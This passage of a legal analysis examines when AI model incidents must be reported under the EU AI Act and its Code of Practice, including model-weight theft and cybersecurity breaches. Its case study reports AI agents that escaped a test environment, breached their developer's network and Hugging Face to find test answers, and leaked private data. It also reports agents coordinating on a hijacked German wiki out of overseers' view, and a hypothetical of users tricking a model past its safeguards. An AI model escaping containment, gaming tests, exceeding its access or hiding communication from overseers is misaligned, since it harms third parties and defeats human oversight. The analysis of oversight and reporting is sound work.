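Unlike Article 73, the Code also sets deadlines for later reports. A signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For example, a company that discovers on 1 June that somebody has copied its model must report by 6 June. If it reports on 6 June and resolves the incident on 10 August, its updates are due by 4 July and 1 August, and its final report is due by 9 October.

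An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A signatory cannot recover a stolen copy of its model, but it could still declare the incident resolved after improving its own security. The Code leaves this decision largely to the signatory, which is a weakness because the regular updates stop once the incident is resolved.

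Signatories can cover several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

### Mental harm and the model's "involvement"

The Code expressly includes mental harm, whereas Article 3(49) refers only to "a person's health". This clarifies the definition more than it extends it, since health in ordinary English includes mental health. The Code differs in practice because it does not repeat the draft guidance's test of impaired life activities, which someone with a delusion who still goes to work might not meet. Under the Code, the developer would have to assess how serious the delusion itself is, and could not dismiss the case just because the person still functions.

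Under the Code, signatories should also consider risks to public mental health when they assess a model. This makes sense because many people talk to these models every day, and a model can affect a user's mind much more easily than their body.

The other difference in wording is that Measure 9.3 refers to cases in which a model's "involvement" led to harm, and does not mention a malfunction. Suppose a criminal tricks a model into writing ransomware, a program that locks its victims' files until they pay. The ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because an operation is delayed. The developer might deny that the model malfunctioned, since it did what its user asked. But the model was involved, and the root cause analysis must cover how users got around its safeguards. The Code also has no equivalent of paragraph 14 of the draft guidance, which excludes incidents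 due to wrong and unexpected use.

The model's involvement must have *led to* the harm. If the criminal wrote the ransomware alone and used the model only to translate the ransom note, the patient would have died anyway, and the developer has nothing to report.

It is less certain that the word removes the need for an incident or malfunction. The Commission keeps that requirement in its July guidelines, and the Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions. The difference is small in practice if "incident" includes harmful results of normal operation, as it should. A developer that relied on the narrow meaning would also have to explain why it must report a wrong answer but not working ransomware written by its model.

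### Is the theft of a model a serious incident?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. For this reason, signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself.

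Nothing in Article 3(49) corresponds to the theft of a model's weights. Copying the weights does not in itself injure anyone or damage infrastructure. The developer still has its files, so it is doubtful that the theft harms property. The consequences may be grave, for example if the thief uses the model to design a weapon, but they may come years later or not at all.

The category also seems to cover both attacks on the developer and attacks by the developer's model on others, as happened to Hugging Face. The European Commission's July guidelines refer more narrowly to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but an attack that a model carries out on someone else's servers is arguably related to the model. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading, because it justifies the category partly by Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A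 model that breaks into other people's computers is an obvious example of such a risk.

The difficulty comes from the first sentence of the Code's glossary, under which the Act's definition applies and prevails over any competing interpretation when the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act. Article 3 defines "serious incident", and the glossary has no entry of its own for the term. There are several ways to reconcile this with a category missing from the Act's definition.

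One option is to treat cybersecurity breaches as an extra commitment. The Code is voluntary, so its signatories can promise more than the Act requires, and companies that did not sign have no such duty. This fits the structure of Measure 9.3, which lists breaches alongside the other harms. But the glossary was presumably meant to prevent this kind of divergence, and the Code's stated purpose is to help companies show that they comply with the Act, not to add to their duties.

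Another possibility is that the category only sets a deadline for breaches that already meet one of the four limbs. Suppose attackers break into a chatbot company and publish the private conversations of 300,000 users. If the company had failed to secure the data as the law requires, it has infringed data protection law, and the breach falls under limb (c). The company would then have to report within five days instead of 15. This reading fits the glossary best. However, the category would then seldom apply to the theft of weights, the case the Code mentions first, because such a theft will rarely meet a limb when it happens.

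A provider that tried to avoid this result by fitting the theft into limb (c) would stretch the limb too far. The argument would be that Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and one aim of the Act is to protect fundamental rights, so a theft made possible by poor security might count as an infringement of an obligation intended to protect those rights. But Article 55(1)(d) protects rights only indirectly, and a skilled attacker can defeat even adequate security.

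The Commission holds that "serious incident" has a broader meaning for models. Under paragraph 103, the legal duty itself covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it binds providers whether or not they have signed the Code. The Code supports this indirectly, because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. If Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, as the Commission argues in the draft guidance, the term has no definition for models and needs one.

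The table shows where the three interpretations lead to different results. "All providers" means all providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Event | Extra commitment for signatories | Deadline only | Broader meaning for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no further harm so far | Signatories report | Nobody has to report | All providers report |
| A model breaks into a company's servers and copies its source code | Signatories report | Probably nobody has to report | All providers report |
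| A model's attack on a chemical plant causes an explosion that seriously injures a worker | All providers report | All providers report | All providers report |
| A developer blocks an attack on its servers before anyone gets in | Nobody has to report | Nobody has to report | Nobody has to report |

The broader meaning serves the purpose of the duty best. An authority that supervises the most capable models needs to know that a criminal group has obtained one before anybody dies. But the legal argument for this meaning is not strong. The Commission takes the four limbs from Article 3(49) and adds cybersecurity breaches, which the article does not list, because they may have implications for the duties on systemic risk and cybersecurity. That explains why the AI Office wants to hear about breaches, but not why they are serious incidents. Recital 115 also deals with incidents and cybersecurity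 separately, saying that providers should report incidents and keep their models secure. And EU courts expect a rule to be clear enough for companies to foresee when breaking it could lead to a fine.

A court could therefore easily decide that the Act does not require a company to report a theft that has harmed nobody. By comparison, California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a critical safety incident specifically for models, and includes the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU could remove the doubt by adding a separate definition for models to Article 3. Until then, a signatory that discovers a theft should report it within five days, because the Commission expects a report and sending one takes little effort.

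### When is a breach "serious"?

Neither the Code nor the guidelines explain when a cybersecurity breach is serious, and companies are already deciding this for themselves. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes a case involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

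There was no breach if OpenAI is right, or if the researchers are right but the agents failed, because a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is a near miss. Only a successful intrusion would raise the question of seriousness. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, although it did report the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly, which is plausible, but the published rules leave a lot of room for a narrow interpretation.

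In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could make it easier to predict which incidents are reportable by listing a few criteria, such as whether the intruder gained access to weights or personal data, how long the access lasted and whether a model acted without instructions. The RubyGems case also shows why Measure 9.1 matters, since outsiders made the incident public.

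### The reporting template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) summarises the Commission as saying that the template would make reporting consistent and transparent. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require providers to submit their reports through EU SEND, a secure document platform.

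The law firm act legal says one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives four reports on one theft over four months needs to know which is the latest and whether the company considers the matter closed.

Recital (j) of the Code also provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this principle to data protection law, under which a company that notifies a data breach does not automatically face sanctions, but doubts whether it will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the principle only prevents the AI Office from treating the existence of a report as proof that the company broke the law. It does not give the company immunity. The root cause analysis may describe a safeguard that the company knew was faulty, and nothing in the Code prevents the AI Office from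 asking further questions about it. Article 55(3) protects companies more reliably by requiring the authorities to keep trade secrets and other information in the reports confidential.

Companies that feared a fine for every report would interpret "serious" as narrowly as they could. The Commission can reward openness to some extent, because when it sets a fine it may treat commitments a company has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor.

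### Providers that did not sign

The duty to report comes from the Act, so a company cannot avoid it by refusing to sign the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incident reporting. A company that signed only the other chapters would, like Meta, have made no commitment under the Code on incident reporting.

Under *Article 55*, providers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission expects them to explain their measures to the AI Office, for instance in a gap analysis against the Code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

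The Code's deadlines do not bind companies that have not signed it, which only have to report without undue delay. A non-signatory that reports a death after 12 days, two days past the Code's deadline, has not automatically broken the law. But the Code is the obvious benchmark for what counts as undue delay, so a company that regularly takes twice as long as the Code allows would need a good explanation, such as having no logs to examine because its model runs on customers' own computers.

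The interpretation of cybersecurity breaches matters most to companies that have not signed the Code. Under the July guidelines, they have to report the theft of a model just as signatories do. If reporting these breaches is only an extra commitment in the Code, non-signatories have no such duty, and the AI Office may learn of a theft from the press. Non-signatories are therefore the most likely to challenge paragraph 103 in court.

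According to the Code's objectives, adhering to it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, but it can investigate them like any other provider. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their obligations (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

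## Was the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026 a serious incident?

The breach was almost certainly a serious incident under the Commission's interpretation of the term for models. It probably wasn't one under the wording of Article 3(49) alone, because there is no good evidence that it led to any of the four harms listed there. The model that did most of the damage may also fall outside the Act, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

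### What happened

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents built on these models left their test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

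Most of the intrusion came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. A week after its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that it had never meant to release this model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part. They repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

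Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, spending a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of METR's findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

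Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI also told the AI Office.

### The event and its cause

None of this involves a high-risk use, so Article 73 is irrelevant and only the duty for general-purpose models in Article 55 can apply.

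The breach was an incident even under the Commission's narrow description, an unplanned deviation in performance. OpenAI could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the models found and exploited weaknesses in software, as the test required. But they were supposed to attack the software in the test, not another company, and OpenAI itself calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

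Article 3(49) also requires the incident to involve an AI *system*. This requirement is easier to meet here than with a stolen model, because an agent combines a model with tools and other software that let the model act. Each of the 700 agents was therefore arguably an AI system, although OpenAI was not selling it in that form.

The agents clearly caused the breach under the but-for test, since it would not have happened without them. Other causes included login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, but an event can have several but-for causes. OpenAI also could not blame the breach on a user's mistake, because it was testing the agents itself.

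It is much harder to say what harm the breach led to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform. On 16 July it was still checking whether the breach had affected customer or partner data.

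### The four limbs

Limb (a), which covers death and serious harm to a person's health, is not met. Nobody died, and there are no reports of injury or illness. Hugging Face thanked employees who had worked around the clock, but a few exhausting days are not serious harm to health.

The annex to the CER Directive includes cloud computing and data centres, so parts of a platform like Hugging Face could conceivably be critical infrastructure. That would depend on whether an essential service could not function without the platform, which might be true of a hospital that runs its software there.

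The disruption was reversible, so the question makes no difference here. Hugging Face closed the gaps, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Limb (b) would require a much worse disruption, such as the permanent loss of records that an essential service relied on.

Limb (c), which concerns fundamental rights, is the most plausible of the four. If the agents gained access to personal data, somebody may have infringed data protection law, but access alone does not prove it. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the victim's security was inadequate. Hugging Face may therefore have lost personal data without breaching any obligation.

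OpenAI might have infringed data protection law instead, since its agents copied data without permission. But that law mainly binds whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and nobody at OpenAI decided to take anything from Hugging Face. The EU's 2013 directive on cyberattacks is also hard to apply. It requires member states to punish people who break into computer systems *intentionally*, and it is doubtful whether its main aim is to protect fundamental rights.

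Whether the breach met limb (c) depends on whether the copied data included personal data about people in the EU, and whether either company had neglected a duty to protect it. OpenAI mentions only "limited private data". Some of it was material for testing AI models, which may not concern any real person. Limb (c) would be met if, for example, the agents had taken the names and private messages of 50,000 users because of a security gap that Hugging Face had known about for months.

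The agents did no known physical damage to property or the environment. Hugging Face had to pay for repairs and outside forensic specialists, but the companies have not published a figure, and the cost of investigating an attack may be purely economic loss rather than property damage. Whether data counts as property is also unsettled. Even if it does, the agents mostly copied data instead of destroying it.

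Limb (d) is probably not met. The best argument that it is met concerns the test data that GPT-5.6 Sol agents made public. A test of AI models loses much of its value once the answers are online, because later models can look them up. The test's owner might have to write a new one. But this loss is more like the loss of a trade secret than damage to property, and nobody has shown that it was serious.

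### A serious cybersecurity breach

If the breach meets no limb of the Act's definition, the duty to report depends on "serious cybersecurity breach", a category added by the Code of Practice and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Neither defines "serious", but this breach would meet any sensible test. The agents had extensive control over parts of another company's production systems for days, they obtained credentials and private data, and no human had told them to do it. Hugging Face considered the breach serious enough to report to law enforcement.

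OpenAI signed the Code, so it had to report the breach if the category is an additional promise by signatories. It also had to report it if the Commission is right that "serious incident" has a broader meaning for models. Under the one remaining reading, the category only sets a deadline for incidents that already meet a limb of the definition, and OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach.

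Signatories have five days after learning of their model's involvement. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, which gave it until 25 July.

OpenAI may have had an earlier deadline. Agents had already been getting around restrictions in its own network for weeks. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, and on 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. If that activity was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

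A report might not have prevented the breach, since the AI Office could hardly have reacted within a day. OpenAI says that the people who handled the July incident did not know the full significance of what the agents had been doing. But a company that has to write down a chain of events and a root cause is more likely to notice that two teams have each seen part of the same problem. The Commission could specify when a model's intrusion into its own developer's network counts as a serious incident.

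In the United States, California, New York and Illinois all require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", and define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach may well not qualify. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials came to the same view. OpenAI told Brussels about the breach, although according to those officials it did not have to report it in California, its home state.

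The laws are closer than the results suggest. Without the cybersecurity category, the EU definition also depends on harm that has already happened.

### Does the duty cover a model that was never on the market?

Under Article 3 of the Act, a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business. By this definition, OpenAI is the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not of Internal Model 1.

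The reporting duty is easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Internal Model 1. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol for its own purposes and with reduced safeguards, but in the Code's glossary "model" includes versions without safeguards and "use" includes use by the provider. It would be strange if a company could escape the duty by switching off the safety features of a model it was already selling. Because GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the breach and published private data, OpenAI had something to report even if Internal Model 1 is outside the Act. However, if GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale before August 2025, the duty would not bind OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol until August 2027.

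For Internal Model 1, the texts conflict. There are three main arguments that the Act does not apply to it:

- The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.
- The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied a product. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treats this as a gap in the Act.

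Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions" does not seem to cover this test, even though the agents reached the internet. The Act uses that term for tests that a provider deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had tried to keep this test inside.

The strongest argument on the other side is the European Commission's view that everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run is the same model, "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". The Commission expects the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of that run (section 2.2 of its July 2025 guidelines).

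Whether Internal Model 1 shares a pre-training run with a released model is therefore crucial. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the later, reinforcement learning stage of its training took place in May and June 2026. Neither fact establishes which pre-training run produced the underlying model. If Internal Model 1 and a released model came from the same run, the Commission would treat them as a single model that was already on the market, regardless of the label "internal-only".

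If Internal Model 1 had its own pre-training run, there is still a case for including it, but a weaker one. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for training compute, and it may learn this before training starts. The Act's rules for models with systemic risk therefore begin to apply well before launch. Recital 97 states that such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but its next sentence excludes models used before their launch for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping.

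The word "sole" may matter in future cases. A company that never sells its best model but uses it every day to write the software behind its products is no longer using it only for research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that develop their own successors, since much of that work happens inside companies.

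The table shows how the answer varies with the model that caused the breach.

| Model | Does its provider have to report a serious cybersecurity breach? |
|---|---|
| On the EU market, but tested without its usual safeguards | Yes, on the Commission's interpretation |
| Unreleased, from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Yes, on the Commission's interpretation |
| Unreleased, from its own pre-training run, with a launch planned | Disputed |
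| Unreleased, from its own pre-training run, and meant only for research | Probably not |

Bastians and Herbosch say that future breaches may not be reportable, and the difference between the first and last rows shows one way this could happen. If Internal Model 1 alone had broken into Hugging Face, the damage would have been much the same, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not telling the AI Office.

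Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. That seems to be an accurate description of the law, but it is hard to defend as policy. Companies often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, before anyone outside has seen them, so an exemption for internal models would exclude some of the most informative incidents from the reporting duty. Legislators could close the gap by making the duty apply from the start of pre-training, whether or not the company plans a launch.

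### What the Commission has said and asked

The Commission has maintained that the existing rules are enough. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In September, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that the obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This repeats the guidelines but does not explain what happens when a model is pre-trained but not launched.

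The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked companies how they protect their models from security threats, allow independent outsiders to test them and monitor them after launch. According to Mätzler, it sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be useful in cases like this one, where a team inside the company saw warning signs about six weeks before the breach.

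Such tests have affected other companies too. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

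In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what had changed since, which suggests that the reports it had received were incomplete. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters for incident reporting because OpenAI worked out why its agents behaved as they did partly by reading the reasoning that the models write down before they act. If later models write down less of their reasoning in readable form, a root cause analysis could become largely guesswork.

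Besides requesting information, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, restrict a model's availability, or order a recall. Restricting or recalling Internal Model 1 would have achieved nothing, because it was never available in the EU and OpenAI deactivated it on its own initiative. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider can always answer that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify what they could demand instead, such as limits on internet access until the company has solved the problem.

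GovAI points out that the EU rules also don't require an outside investigation after an incident, so nobody has to check a company's report independently. Wijk and colleagues could investigate because OpenAI let them in, and GovAI thinks the limited scope of such voluntary inquiries left important questions unanswered. The incident is also harder to classify because OpenAI knows several of the deciding facts, including the origin of Internal Model 1, that outsiders mostly don't.

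### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. According to TNW, which cites Reuters, the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

Unlike the RubyGems case, this breach led to a formal report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received it but did not say when, as PYMNTS also notes.

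The wiki is a much weaker candidate for a serious incident than the Hugging Face breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that it meets none of the definition's four limbs. Nobody was hurt, no infrastructure failed, and thousands of odd posts on an abandoned website hardly count as serious harm to property.

The cybersecurity category probably does not apply. The wiki was community-edited, and if anyone could post there, the agents did not have to break in. They misused the site as a spammer would. The category would apply if they had got past a login or taken over an administrator's account.

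OpenAI may therefore have reported something it did not have to report. Hennis suggests that the Code made this easier, because under its recitals a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis also suggests that a narrow reading of the definition would have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more. Publicity was probably another reason, since researchers and journalists had already made the episode known and OpenAI would have gained little by not telling the AI Office.

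The report could only have been late if the wiki was a serious incident, since otherwise no deadline applied. In that case, a report sent in early September, weeks after the leadership found out, would have missed the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach and quite possibly the 15-day deadline for most other harms. The date that Regnier withheld would help to establish whether the report was late.

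The episode looks more like a near miss. Apart from the Model Report updates, the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and to reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. Outsiders found the posts on public forums, which the Code lists among the places a company can monitor for signs of how its models are being used. But these measures mostly produce internal work, and the AI Office may not hear about it.

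That is unfortunate, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through an unauthorised message board. If OpenAI had noticed the wiki in the spring and been required to report it, the AI Office could have asked about this behaviour before July.
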